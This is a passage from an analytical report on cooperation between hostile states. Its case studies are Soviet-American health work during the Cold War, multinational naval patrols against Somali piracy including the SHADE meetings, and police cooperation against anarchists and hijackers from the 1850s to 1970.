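The Soviet contribution to the eradication campaign was real despite the weapon programme, and the Soviet vaccine saved a great many lives. Different parts of the state had different goals, and the health officials who worked with Henderson had no power over the military. But two decades of Soviet work with the WHO did not stop the weapon programme, which is evidence against the functionalist view that joint technical work makes states less hostile.

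The Soviet smallpox weapon also complicates the claim that the cooperation was durable. The Americans did not know how far work on the weapon had gone, so its discovery never tested the partnership. Had they learned of it in 1972, they might have stopped sharing samples and laboratory methods with Soviet virologists. Access to the virus was part of the cooperation, because a Moscow institute was one of the two main laboratories that analysed specimens for the eradication programme.

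### The health agreement after Afghanistan

The campaign found its last natural case before the worst years of the late Cold War, so the agreement on medical science and public health that the two governments signed in Moscow in May 1972 is a better test of whether health work can survive a crisis. Becker Medical Library's *Comrades in Science?* traces the agreement to conversations at a WHO gathering. Work under the agreement began with cancer, heart disease and environmental health. It was one of eleven science and technology agreements the governments made between 1972 and 1974.

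In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States cut funding for scientific cooperation with it, and in 1982 let the agreements on space, energy and general science expire in response to martial law in Poland. It kept the health agreement and extended it to May 1987. The declassified American papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* compare American participation in 1982 with the level in 1979:

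| Field | 1982 exchanges as a share of 1979 |
|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% |
| Health and artificial heart research | 54% |
| Transport | 50% |
| Environment | 45% |
| Agriculture | 21% |
| General science and technology | 11% |
| Oceans | 5% |
| Energy | 0% |

Cooperation fared better in health than in most fields, but it fared better still in atomic energy research, so humanitarian feeling cannot fully explain it. American officials said they were going ahead with work that particularly benefited the United States, and named health, the environment and safety. In physics, the Soviet Union was supplying detectors and other equipment worth millions of dollars.

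Much of the medical research continued. Doctors in the two countries were comparing treatments for severe heart disease in 1,648 patients, about a third of them Soviet, and sending the results to a computer centre in Seattle. In 1982 laboratories exchanged unusual strains of influenza, which could help each country prepare for an epidemic. The American coordinators for heart research reported that data still moved freely "even in the midst of political tensions".

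American officials worried about relative gains even in health cooperation. By the official count, Soviet visitors under the health agreements spent about five times as many hours in the United States in fiscal year 1981 as Americans spent in the Soviet Union. The officials judged that one programme for individual scientists had favoured the Soviet side since 1979. They suspended it in 1982 and planned to resume it at a "controlled rate" that would keep the benefits equal.

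Washington's ban on high-level contacts did slower damage, because the joint committees could not meet to plan new projects without senior officials. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, the United States cancelled a visit by the director of its National Institutes of Health. American officials warned that several medical projects would soon finish with nothing to replace them. They wrote that they had preserved the structure of five agreements, including those on health, "while watching them atrophy".

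In a June 1984 speech published by the Reagan Library (1984), President Ronald Reagan announced steps to revive the health agreement and several others. He acknowledged that activity under them had fallen because their committees had not met. *Culture talks for U.S. Russia* (Press, 1984) reported that the general agreement on exchanges had expired in 1980 after President Jimmy Carter suspended talks on renewing it. The two governments signed a new one in November 1985. A later agreement on academic exchanges, published by the National Academies, still cited the 1972 health agreement as part of its basis.

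The health agreement therefore counts as durable cooperation, although it operated at about half its earlier level. Doctors kept existing projects going because they needed one another's data, but they could not start enough new ones without their governments. Several more years of sanctions might have ended the work even if nobody had cancelled the agreement.

### Did health work improve wider relations?

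Some scientists think this history offers a way to repair political relations. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, recommended drawing on it to ease tensions over Ukraine, Syria and alleged cyberattacks. The order of events gives little support to this hope. The large Soviet polio trials of 1959 were followed by the downing of an American spy plane in 1960, the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Vargha describes holes that opened in the Iron Curtain for polio and closed again afterwards. Smallpox was officially declared eradicated in 1980, the same year the United States boycotted the Moscow Olympics.

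Political relations seem to have affected health work more than the reverse. The thaw of the mid-1950s allowed Chumakov to visit Sabin, and leaders signed the health agreement at a summit whose main business was nuclear weapons. When relations worsened after 1979, medical exchanges shrank. Shared research also did not stop hostile propaganda about health. In the 1980s, while the agreement was still in force, the Soviet Union spread the false story that the American military had created AIDS.

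Cooperation did spread to neighbouring tasks within medicine, as functionalists predict. Imperial & Global Forum's *There is no Cold War* (2019) describes how polio researchers used the WHO to find new partners, while the WHO used their networks to become a body that coordinated and checked vaccine work. By the early 1960s, specialists in viruses carried by ticks and insects had also moved from bilateral exchanges to a WHO network, according to *Arbovirology and Cold War Collaborations*.

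The best candidate for wider spillover came from heart research. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov knew each other through joint work on sudden cardiac death. In 1980 they extended their working relationship from medicine to security by helping to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. But the arms agreement of 1987 had larger causes, including a new Soviet leader and a strained Soviet economy, and it would be hard to show that the agreement depended on the doctors.

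### What made the cooperation possible

Measured by the report's three questions, the Cold War cases come out as follows.

| Case | Did the danger start it? | Did it survive a crisis? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | Largely, once the thaw allowed contact | Yes, Hungary and Berlin | Within virology |
| Smallpox eradication | Only in part, after a seven-year delay | Yes, but the Soviet weapon stayed secret | To other vaccination programmes |
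| 1972 health agreement | Only in part; détente made it possible | Yes, at about half strength | Possibly, through the doctors' peace movement |

A common danger can help start cooperation between enemies, but it was not enough in any of these cases. The sceptics are right that cooperation on smallpox came late and that joint work depended on political thaws. They are too pessimistic about whether cooperation lasts once it has begun, because the joint work continued through the invasion of Hungary, the Vietnam War and, less securely, the war in Afghanistan. Soviet leaders did use victories over disease to show that their system worked, but fear of unrest explains little of the cooperation because smallpox no longer threatened either regime.

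A technical fix seems to have been essential. Sabin's strains gave virologists something definite to exchange and test. The malaria campaign had far more money than the early smallpox programme, but it lost its main tool as mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. The two countries could also cooperate on vaccines without agreeing on how to run a society, but they could not do this in psychiatry. The health agreement covered mental health too, but there was no activity in that area in 1981 or 1982, and American officials considered the subject sensitive because the Soviet Union was reported to treat dissidents as mental patients.

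Neither government profited from disease in the other's country in peacetime, which also helped them cooperate. A paralysed child in Ohio did not benefit Moscow, and a smallpox outbreak in Asia could send infected travellers to either country. Neither superpower blamed the other for causing polio or smallpox, as China and the United States did over COVID-19. The secret weapon programme shows how this lack of incentive can fail to hold, since a disease that harms everyone in peacetime may still be useful to a state that expects a war.

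A neutral body helped more to make the results of cooperation acceptable than to start it. Sabin and Chumakov began cooperating without the WHO, but American officials wanted the opinion of a WHO inspector before they believed the Soviet results. With smallpox, the WHO let both governments contribute without giving a rival the credit. East Germany offered polio vaccine without going through a neutral body, and West Germany turned it down.

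The effect of a clear end point is harder to assess, because only the smallpox programme reached one. Johnson could support it as a ten-year project, and officials could report progress by counting the countries that still had cases. The health agreement had no such end point, so each government had to keep deciding whether new projects were worth the political drawbacks. Fraud and hacking are more like the problems covered by the health agreement than like smallpox, since arresting one gang does not prevent another from forming.

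## Piracy off Somalia: how rival navies worked in the same waters

Cooperation off Somalia depended on naval officers who might one day have to fight each other, whereas the doctors and virologists who kept Soviet-American health work going mostly had no part in preparing for war. Between 2005 and 2011, Somali pirates attacked more than 1,000 vessels and captured more than 200, according to *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence of a Past Problem* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI. The pirates held ships and crews of many nationalities until the owners paid a ransom.

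Russia and NATO members sent warships while relations between them were worsening. Russia fought a war with Georgia in August 2008, and NATO responded by suspending its regular meetings with Moscow. In September pirates captured the *Faina*, a Ukrainian ship loaded with 33 tanks, and Russia sent a frigate. In November that frigate and a British one went to help a Danish cargo ship under attack.

### UN resolutions and the Bahrain meetings

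International law lets any state seize pirates on the high seas. Somali pirates could escape into the territorial waters within 12 nautical miles of the coast. Only Somalia could arrest them there, and its government had no working navy. In June 2008 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1816 (2008)* allowed states that cooperated with that government to pursue pirates in those waters for six months. In December *Resolution 1851 (2008)* opened Somalia's land and airspace to these operations and urged states to set up a common point of contact. The December resolution cited letters in which Somalia's president had asked for help. China and Russia usually object to foreign forces on another state's territory, but they voted for both resolutions, which had Somalia's consent. Ten days after the second vote, two Chinese destroyers and a supply ship left for the Gulf of Aden.

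The Contact Group, which 24 states founded in January 2009, became the common point of contact. Bueger (2013), in *Counter-Piracy, Communities of Practice and New Security Alignments*, describes a body with no charter or secretariat that grew to 70 member states. Its working groups dealt with matters such as law, shipping companies and the pirates' finances. Members reported twice a year on what they had done, so a government that had promised ships and sent none had to explain itself to the others.

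The patrols began in August 2008, when the Combined Maritime Forces, an American-led naval coalition headquartered in Bahrain, marked out a narrow rectangular patrol area between Somalia and Yemen and gave each participating warship a sector. In 2009 the coalition and the European Union's naval mission, Operation Atalanta, added a protected transit corridor through the Gulf of Aden. Merchant ships entered it in groups at set times, and warships spaced along the route could reach any that came under attack.

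The navies coordinated at meetings in Bahrain called Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE), which the American-led coalition, the EU and NATO started in December 2008. MarineLink's *Bahrain Meeting on Counterpiracy* (2009) reported that senior officers from China, Russia and India were attending by July 2009. The meetings included 27 countries by 2012. Officers compared patrol areas, escort timetables and surveillance flights to cover gaps and avoid duplicating work.

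China worked mostly alone for its first year off Somalia. CIMSEC's *China's Growing Role in Counter-Piracy Operations* dates the change to 19 October 2009, when pirates hijacked the Chinese bulk carrier *De Xin Hai*, a capture that closer coordination might have prevented. In early 2012, China, India and Japan agreed to coordinate their separate convoys. South Korea had joined by June, according to Combined Maritime Forces' *40th SHADE Conference Held in Bahrain* (2017).

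### Why deconfliction was enough

Policy Forum (2015), an Australian website, argues that a single commander, which armed forces working together usually want, would have weakened the effort off Somalia because several states would have withdrawn their ships rather than obey another state's admiral. The area was so large that the number of ships mattered more than tight control over them.

Working together also required the navies to reveal little about themselves. Pirates could listen to open radio, and a British ship could not give a Chinese one access to its secure channels. So officers used Mercury, an online chat system outside their secret networks, where any participant could report a suspicious boat or ask who had a helicopter nearby. These messages gave positions and requests without revealing codes or how well weapons performed. Bueger considers Mercury one of SHADE's greatest successes,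 partly because sailors could use it without going through diplomats.

Telling the truth about its patrol plans also served each navy's own interest. Suppose two navies have one ship each and the corridor has two halves. If both ships patrol the same half, each country gains 5. If they patrol different halves, each gains 10. Neither navy benefits from lying, because a lie may send both ships to the same half and halve the liar's own gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each government does better by cheating. Because both countries gain equally, the bargain can also withstand considerable worry about relative gains, as the smallpox bargain could.

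This example leaves out the temptation to send no ship and rely on everyone else's. According to Policy Forum, many states resisted it partly because they wanted warships in such an important stretch of sea anyway. Each could also give priority to merchant ships that mattered to it. Policy Forum calls piracy a "Goldilocks problem", serious enough to attract warships but not so serious that governments wanted to manage every detail from home. Even at the peak, pirates attacked less than one per cent of the ships that passed through.

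The system could work even when the politics were awkward. In October 2013 a South Korean warship broke down and could not escort the *Guihua*, a merchant ship from Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. According to Erickson and Strange's *Six Years at Sea… and Counting* (2015), China published the *Guihua*'s position where the EU mission could see it, while a Chinese frigate came to take over the escort.

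### The American and Chinese exercises

The United States and China went beyond deconfliction and held joint exercises. In September 2012 the destroyer USS *Winston S. Churchill* and the Chinese frigate *Yiyang* jointly practised boarding a suspected pirate vessel in the Gulf of Aden. In August 2013 the destroyers USS *Mason* and *Harbin* held a longer exercise, in which helicopters from each navy landed on the other's ship. A third exercise followed in December 2014.

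These exercises may have helped the two navies agree on other things. In April 2014 they and other Pacific navies adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea, and that summer China joined a large American-led exercise off Hawaii for the first time. But both governments were trying to improve military relations in those years, which could explain all these steps.

The cooperation off Somalia did not extend to the South China Sea. In December 2013, less than four months after the *Mason* exercise, a Chinese naval ship cut in front of the American cruiser *Cowpens* there, and the cruiser had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. In 2018 the United States withdrew China's invitation to the Hawaii exercise because of Chinese military construction on disputed islands. China cancelled regular talks on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives,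 visited Taiwan. The two countries did not dispute who owned the Gulf of Aden, so their navies could work together there without having to settle any disagreement.

### Who reduced piracy?

The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), part of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), has counted attacks since 1991. The figures below for 2011 to 2013 come from ICC's *Somali pirate clampdown caused drop in global piracy* (2014), and the 2015 figure comes from ICC's *IMB: Maritime piracy hotspots persist worldwide* (2016). The figures for 2009, 2010 and 2014 come from Business Insider's *These maps show how devastating Somali pirates used to be*. Later figures come from MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) and The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026).

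| Year | Attacks by Somali pirates |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 217 |
| 2010 | 219 |
| 2011 | 237 |
| 2012 | 75 |
| 2013 | 15 |
| 2014 | 11 |
| 2015 | 0 |
| 2016–2023 | Fewer than 13 in any year |
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 5 |
| January–September 2026 | 15 |

Policy Forum uses a lower count, with 174 attacks in 2011 and two in 2014, but the fall is just as steep.

Attacks rose for more than two years after the warships arrived, so patrols alone cannot explain the later fall in attacks. Warships made the Gulf of Aden more dangerous for pirates, who moved into the Indian Ocean and used captured vessels as bases. Navies then became more aggressive. ICC's *Piracy falls in 2012* (2013) credits them with pre-emptive strikes and action against these "mother ships". In May 2012, EU helicopters destroyed pirate boats and fuel on a Somali beach.

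In the same period, shipowners put razor wire along the rails, sailed faster and kept farther from the coast, and many hired armed guards. The Lowy Institute's *Pirates and privateers* estimated that more than a quarter of commercial ships had armed security on board, and pirates rarely if ever captured a ship with guards. Ashore, the Puntland region built up a marine police force with money from the United Arab Emirates. Somalia also formed a new central government in 2012, which the ICC thought had a stabilising influence.

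All these changes came within about two years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Guards are probably the best single explanation for the sudden drop, because they became common just before it and could protect ships far from any patrol. But owners who paid for guards were also likely to take other precautions, and a crew that held off an attack still needed a warship to deal with the pirates.

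RUSI notes that none of the six commercial ships seized between late April and September 2026 had armed guards. But warships had also left for other conflicts, more merchant ships were sailing past Somalia, and unusually calm seas made attacks easier. The seizures therefore do not establish what had kept piracy down, and the fall in piracy after 2011 is only partial evidence that rivals worked well together. Whether they kept exchanging plans when relations between them broke down is better evidence.

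### After Crimea

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014, just as Ukraine's largest warship was returning from counter-piracy duty with the EU and NATO. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia and dropped plans for a joint naval escort of the ship that was to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. But Russian officers kept attending SHADE. In November 2017 they presented their latest counter-piracy work alongside Chinese, Indian, Japanese and South Korean officers, according to EU NAVFOR, the EU's naval mission. Russian officers attended again a year later, according to Combined Maritime Forces' *CMF and EU NAVFOR Welcomes International Delegates to 43rd SHADE Conference* (2018).

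Contact between the Chinese and Indian navies off Somalia also survived a dispute on land. In April 2017, after pirates boarded the bulk carrier *OS 35*, a Chinese team went aboard to clear the ship while an Indian naval helicopter gave cover, although Chinese accounts gave the credit to China alone. From June to August, Chinese and Indian soldiers faced each other on the Doklam plateau in the Himalayas, in their most serious confrontation for decades. Both navies still attended SHADE that November.

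Gippner (2016), in *Antipiracy and unusual coalitions in the Indian Ocean region*, treated the patrols as a way for China and India to build confidence in each other. Any confidence they built did not prevent a clash on their border in June 2020 that killed soldiers on both sides.

The evidence that this cooperation can last has been weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. SHADE still meets, and its October 2025 meeting drew more than 150 participants from navies, shipping companies and universities (EU NAVFOR, *53rd Edition of SHADE*, 2025). But it is less certain that Russia still takes part. Russia, China and Iran have also held their own naval exercises in the Gulf of Oman, including anti-piracy drills. SHADE went from meeting monthly in 2009 to twice a year by 2018 and about once a year more recently, mainly because there was so little piracy to discuss.

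### The end of the UN authority

The Security Council's permission to pursue pirates into Somali waters lapsed on 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion of Ukraine, but it was already at risk before the invasion. The Kenya Times reported that Somalia had opposed it for years. In late 2021 the United States, which drafted the resolutions, needed two rounds of negotiations to win a renewal, according to Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2021), and the renewal was for three months instead of the usual year. Somalia then stopped asking for renewals. It said in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative of Somalia* (2022) that the resolution had achieved its purpose, since there had been no recorded attacks for four years.

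The authority to act in Somalia's territorial waters had always depended on Somalia's consent, and it ended when that consent ended. Navies could still stop pirates on the high seas, which had never required Somalia's consent, and EU NAVFOR (2022) announced that the European mission would continue outside territorial waters. But the lapse again gave pirates a safer place to hold captured ships, close to the coast.

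### Pirates return, and the Houthis attack

In November 2023 five armed men seized the tanker *Central Park* in the Gulf of Aden. USS *Mason*, the destroyer from the 2013 exercise, came to its aid and captured the men. The Pentagon complained that three Chinese naval vessels in the area, supposedly there to stop pirates, had not responded to the distress call. In December pirates hijacked the bulk carrier *Ruen*, and Indian commandos recaptured it three months later after 35 pirates surrendered. India sent about a dozen warships to the region but kept them under its own command.

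The response contained the pirates for a time. ICC's *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025* (2026) credited naval patrols and precautions on board with preventing a wider return of piracy. But the response was no longer enough in 2026. Pirates had hijacked eight vessels by the end of September, though Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026) reported the IMB's judgement that the problem was still far smaller than in 2008–2013. On 29 October twelve pirates also took an Iranian fishing dhow, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Somali Pirates Hijack Iranian Dhow, Marking Fourth Off Somalia in 2026* (2026).

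Many warships were still in the region, but Cyrus Mody of the IMB said in gCaptain's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026) that "other maritime security threats are taking precedence" over piracy. Those threats were the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, and the war with Iran.

The Houthi attacks on merchant ships offer an unusually close comparison with Somali piracy. They began in November 2023 in and around the same waters, and the Houthis presented them as support for the Palestinians in Gaza. China had a strong interest in stopping them, since much of its trade with Europe passes through the Red Sea. Yet China and Russia joined neither the American-led coalition of December 2023 nor the EU's new mission, Aspides, two months later. Both abstained when the Security Council condemned the attacks in January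 2024. SHADE discussed the crisis at length, but it could not bring about an agreement that the governments did not want.

One reason is that the Houthis chose their targets based on politics, whereas pirates attacked any ship they could catch. The Houthis said Chinese and Russian ships could pass safely. They did not always keep this promise, and a missile hit a Chinese-owned tanker in March 2024, but a government could still hope to protect its ships by staying out of the coalition. No government could make such a deal with dozens of pirate gangs.

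The other reason is that a campaign against the Houthis helped one side in a larger rivalry. It meant confronting Iran, a partner of both China and Russia, and it soon included American and British air strikes on Yemen. Russia and China also stood to gain from a conflict that used up American missiles and kept American warships away from Europe and the Pacific. Piracy and the Houthi attacks both raised the cost of trade for all the major powers, but fighting piracy did not favor any of them over the others.

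### What China gained from the patrols

Critics say that China went to the Gulf of Aden to learn how to operate far from home and used piracy as an excuse. Erickson and Strange, who used several hundred Chinese sources and interviewed Chinese officers, found a good deal of evidence for the first claim. By 2015 the Chinese navy had spent more than 2,000 days on the mission. Helicopter pilots could fly more hours in a four-month rotation than in a year at home. Several officers who had led patrols rose to senior posts, including two who took command of China's North Sea Fleet in succession. China also sent submarines, which are of little use against pirates in small boats.

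Some of what the crews learned would also help in a war close to China. Grieco would have predicted that other states would therefore refuse to cooperate, but they accepted China's presence. They had little choice, since no country can keep another's warships off the high seas, and they benefited from the extra escorts. By China's count, about half the ships it protected were foreign. Erickson and Strange (2015), in *Chinese Cooperation to Protect Sea-Lane Security*, still call the patrols a successful example of cooperation.

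The second part of the charge concerns Djibouti, a small country on the Gulf of Aden where China opened its first overseas military base in 2017. Beijing described the base as a place to supply its escorts and peacekeepers. Chinese patrol ships did need such a place, having called at Djibouti at least 20 times for supplies and repairs between January 2010 and January 2015. But the IMB recorded no Somali attacks in 2015, when Djibouti's president confirmed the talks about a base, so piracy was probably not China's only reason for building it.

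The United States and France already had bases in Djibouti, and Japan had opened one in 2011, also for counter-piracy, so China was following a common practice. Daily Maverick's *Lapse of Security Council's anti-piracy resolution may spell greater maritime security autonomy* points out that the end of the UN authority made it harder for any foreign government to cite piracy as the reason for its military presence in the region.

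China's own gains, including training for its navy, help to explain why the patrols lasted. A navy that values the training will keep sending ships after most of the pirates have gone. But it may be less eager to rescue another country's tanker, as the Pentagon alleged of China's navy in the *Central Park* case.

### When states used pirates themselves

Rival states have not always wanted to stop pirates. The political scientist Janice Thomson studied several centuries of violence by non-state groups in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994). European rulers had long licensed private ships, called privateers, to rob their enemies in wartime. When peace came, many of the crews went on robbing without a licence. Rulers also protected pirates who brought home a share of the loot or hurt a competitor. As long as governments did this, they could not agree on who counted as a pirate. Thomson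 found that they suppressed piracy only once they had stopped using these crews and accepted responsibility for violence that began on their territory.

The dates fit her argument loosely. Atlantic piracy had declined sharply by about 1730, but the main European powers did not abolish privateering until 1856. Between those dates, Britain's navy and courts did much of the policing of piracy while its government kept licensing privateers. The Barbary corsairs of North Africa fit her argument better. They sailed with the backing of local rulers, and the larger European powers often paid them off and let them prey on weaker competitors. The corsairs' raids ended only after Britain and the Netherlands bombarded Algiers in 1816 and France conquered it in 1830.

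No major power used the Somali pirates, so none lost anything when another navy arrested them. That may change. RUSI mentions unconfirmed reports that the Houthis have given pirate groups training, equipment and money. If Iran's allies were sponsoring pirates, a Chinese or Russian officer at SHADE would have to consider who was backing them. Governments already have this problem with hackers, whom some states tolerate as long as they attack only foreigners.

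On the first of the three questions, piracy started the cooperation. Russia and NATO were barely talking in 2008, so better relations cannot explain it, although the importance of the sea route gave navies another reason to come. On the second, the cooperation was durable. It outlasted Crimea and the Doklam confrontation, but the years since 2022 have not shown that Russia and China would still do their part. On the third, the cooperation hardly spread. SHADE added other dangers to its agenda, but the same navies kept confronting each other in the South China Sea. They also could not agree on a common response to the Houthis, a few hundred miles from where they had escorted each other's ships.

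## Anarchists, hijackers and fentanyl: police cooperation between hostile states

The navies off Somalia agreed that the men they were chasing were criminals, and none of their governments made money from piracy. Police cooperation between hostile states is often harder, because the governments may disagree about whether a suspect is a murderer or a refugee, or one may tolerate a trade that harms only foreigners. Governments have been trying to work around both problems since the 1850s.

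### The police union of 1851

In November 1850 Austria and Prussia nearly went to war over the leadership of the German states. The following April, police officials from both countries met in Dresden to plan how to work together against revolutionaries. The uprisings of 1848 had frightened both monarchies, and Karl von Hinckeldey, the police president of Berlin, believed that exiles in Paris and London were plotting more. He had asked for an "absolutely formless and noiseless conference".

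*International Policing in Nineteenth-Century Europe* (Deflem, 1996) describes how, within a year, the police forces of Austria, Prussia, Saxony, Hanover, Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden had formed the Police Union of German States. Until then, a policeman in Berlin who wanted information from Vienna had to ask his interior minister, who asked the foreign minister, who wrote to the ambassador, who approached the Austrian ministries. The answer came back the same way. Each member now named an official who could write directly to the others. The members also met at least once a year and circulated search papers with details of wanted people.

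The police watched Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, as well as Freemasons, gymnastics clubs and student groups. In 1852 they listed about 1,180 publishers that might print hostile writing. They signed no treaty and made no announcement, though their rulers knew and tacitly approved. Like the secret police of Operation Condor more than a century later, they could cooperate against shared enemies without settling anything else.

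France had those enemies too, and its police were also hunting socialists. But France stayed out of the Union, and Deflem concludes that its antagonism with the German states was stronger than the common interest. The Union could not win over the British police either.

The Union lasted through several bad years between Austria and Prussia, its two largest members, including 1859, when Prussia stayed neutral while Austria lost a war in Italy. It declined after Otto von Bismarck became Prussia's chief minister in 1862 and set out to exclude Austria from German affairs. Some members began to miss meetings, and those who still came spent more time on commerce, health and ordinary crime. Functionalists expect cooperation to grow in this way, but the growth did not save the Union, which ended when Austria and Prussia went to war in 1866.

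### Anarchists and the political-offence exception

Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 people killed by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. Anarchists or former anarchists murdered seven heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912. If the regime-security view is right that frightened rulers cooperate, they should have cooperated against the anarchists.

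One obstacle was the political-offence exception, a rule under which states refuse to hand over people whose crimes were political. Belgium put it into law in 1833, and other countries followed. A government that returns a defeated rebel takes sides in another country's conflict, and the rebel might have joined the government had he won. The rule is easy to apply to a man who prints a banned newspaper or one who robs a bank to pay his debts, but much harder to apply to one who robs a bank to buy rifles for an uprising.

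Anarchist assassins were a hard case of this kind. They killed for political reasons, but they opposed every government, so a country that sheltered them might be their next target. Some lawyers proposed a new category, the "social crime", which Jensen (2018) places between a common crime and a political one. Belgium had adopted a simpler rule in 1856, after an attempt on the life of Napoleon III, that the murder of a foreign head of state no longer counted as a political offence.

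In September 1898 an Italian anarchist stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria to death in Geneva, and that November governments from across Europe sent delegates to a secret conference in Rome. Britain refused to sign the final protocol, and the French ambassador called it worthless. Jensen judges the results more favorably, because more countries adopted the Belgian clause and police officials held two private meetings at which they agreed to exchange more information. They also promoted the *portrait parlé*, a system for describing a face by about a dozen fixed features, such as the shape of the ear. After 60 hours of lessons, an officer could pick out a suspect from a description sent by a foreign colleague. This mattered because few police forces used fingerprints yet and most countries did not require passports.

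After anarchists killed King Umberto I of Italy in 1900 and President William McKinley in 1901, Germany and Russia pressed for a firmer agreement. In March 1904 ten states signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg: Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire, Romania, Serbia, Bulgaria, Denmark, Sweden and Norway. Spain and Portugal joined within months. Each member was to open a central office on anarchists, write directly to the other offices and follow set rules when it expelled someone.

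Italy and the United States had the most recent grievances, but neither signed the secret treaty, and nor did Britain or France. The United States had no national police force that could do its share, and a treaty ratified by the Senate could not be kept secret. Italy feared that other members would send thousands of Italian anarchists home. Spain had already emptied its prisons of anarchists, pushing them over the border or putting them on leaky ships to England. Every government wanted fewer anarchists on its own soil, and the easiest way to achieve that was to send them to a neighbour.

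Jensen could not point to a specific attack that the Rome or St Petersburg agreements had stopped. Italy did not sign the 1904 protocol, yet anarchist violence there had almost vanished by the First World War. Jensen credits the Italian government's tolerance of trade unions and its own network of police and informers abroad. Spain signed the protocol but continued to suffer bombings and assassinations. The Russian secret police did much of their foreign work from Paris, although France had not signed the protocol.

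Cooperation was already weakening before the war. In 1913 and early 1914, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway and Portugal insisted that some or all exchanges about expelled anarchists go through diplomats again. Then, in June 1914, young Bosnian Serbs murdered Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, with weapons from officers in Serbian military intelligence. Austria-Hungary and Serbia had both signed the St Petersburg protocol, but their common fear of assassins did not stop part of the Serbian state from arming assassins against Austria-Hungary. During the war, the protocol operated only among Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies.

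### The FBI leaves Interpol

Police chiefs concluded that they should keep politics out of their cooperation. In 1923 they founded the International Criminal Police Commission in Vienna, which became Interpol. *Bureaucratization and Social Control*, also by Deflem, counts it among the most enduring organisations of its kind. The commission concentrated on ordinary criminals such as forgers and thieves, and in 1948 its members added a rule against involvement in political, religious and racial matters.

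The ban soon failed in a dispute over hijacking. In March 1950 Czechoslovaks fleeing the new communist government took three airliners to an American air base near Munich. Czechoslovakia treated hijacking as an ordinary crime and used the Commission's wanted notices to pursue the refugees it blamed. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI and a vice-president of the Commission, thought Czechoslovakia was using the police to chase political refugees, and he withdrew the FBI in protest. Most of the communist members left in the next few years. The United States formally rejoined in 1958, but the Soviet Union did not join until 1990.

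A ban on political cases lets hostile states cooperate against forgers, but someone has to decide which cases are political. The members had no court that both sides would accept, so both could claim to be following the rule.

### Hijackings between the United States and Cuba

At the time, American officials saw nothing wrong with hijacking planes from communist countries. They answered one Czechoslovak request by saying that such hijackers had fled "with whatever means they could find to escape". They took the same view of hijackings from Cuba after Fidel Castro came to power. Between April 1959 and the summer of 1961, hijackers diverted twelve Cuban planes, most of them to Miami. The United States gave asylum to nine hijackers who had murdered a guard.

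In May 1961 a passenger forced an American airliner to fly to Havana, and by mid-August two more hijackers had done the same. Cuba proposed that each country return the other's hijackers. The Kennedy administration refused because it did not want to send Cubans back to Castro. It agreed only to exchange the stolen planes and boats. In August Che Guevara told one of Kennedy's advisers that talks on hijacking could serve as cover for talks on larger matters, but the Americans turned that down too.

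From 1968 to 1972 hijackers around the world tried to seize 326 aircraft, one every 5.6 days, and took many of them to Cuba. In 1969 they targeted 85 planes, 40 of them from U.S. airlines. That year the United States asked Cuba for a deal on returning hijackers. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, admitted to President Richard Nixon that in 1961 "we refused to consider essentially the same proposal".

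Cuba was willing to negotiate but wanted equal treatment. In September 1969 it passed a law that allowed it to return hijackers to any country that would do the same for Cuba, while keeping the right to grant asylum in extreme cases. The United States offered reciprocity but still expected to give asylum to most of the hijackers who came from Cuba. It also objected to the law's scope. Feldman's *Memorandum from the Assistant Legal Adviser for Inter-American Affairs* records that senators asked why the government could not accept all the crimes in the Cuban law, and officials explained that the law went well beyond hijacking. The talks stalled for three years.

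### The Soviet Union changes its position

The Soviet Union had shown little interest in international rules on hijacking while most of the victims were Western airlines. On 15 October 1970, a Lithuanian father and son, Pranas and Algirdas Brazinskas, boarded a short domestic flight in Soviet Georgia. The father handed the flight attendant a note ordering the pilot to fly to Turkey (Gilbert, *Article Review 121*, 2019). According to the Soviet account, the hijackers killed a flight attendant and wounded three of the crew. *First Soviet hijacking triggers insights into Cold War boundaries* (University of Kansas, 2019) describes it as the first successful hijacking of a Soviet aircraft.

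Moscow asked Turkey to extradite the "criminal" hijackers for trial, according to a news report from the time in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Turkey refused. Twelve days later, two students took a small plane to the Turkish port of Sinop, as Station HYPO's *November 7, 1982 Three Soviet citizens Sunday hijacked a Russian jetliner* (2025) recounts. Turkey granted them asylum but sentenced them to prison.

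In November the Soviet Union joined the UN's civil aviation agency after staying out for more than two decades. In December it supported a new treaty, the Hague Convention, which requires a state that finds a hijacker on its territory to extradite the person or submit the case for prosecution. The Soviet delegates had wanted compulsory extradition. Of the 77 states that took part in the conference, 73 voted for the treaty and Algeria and Chile abstained, according to the UK parliamentary record. The treaty left the political-offence exception in place, so a government could still refuse to extradite a hijacker, but it then had to submit the case for prosecution.

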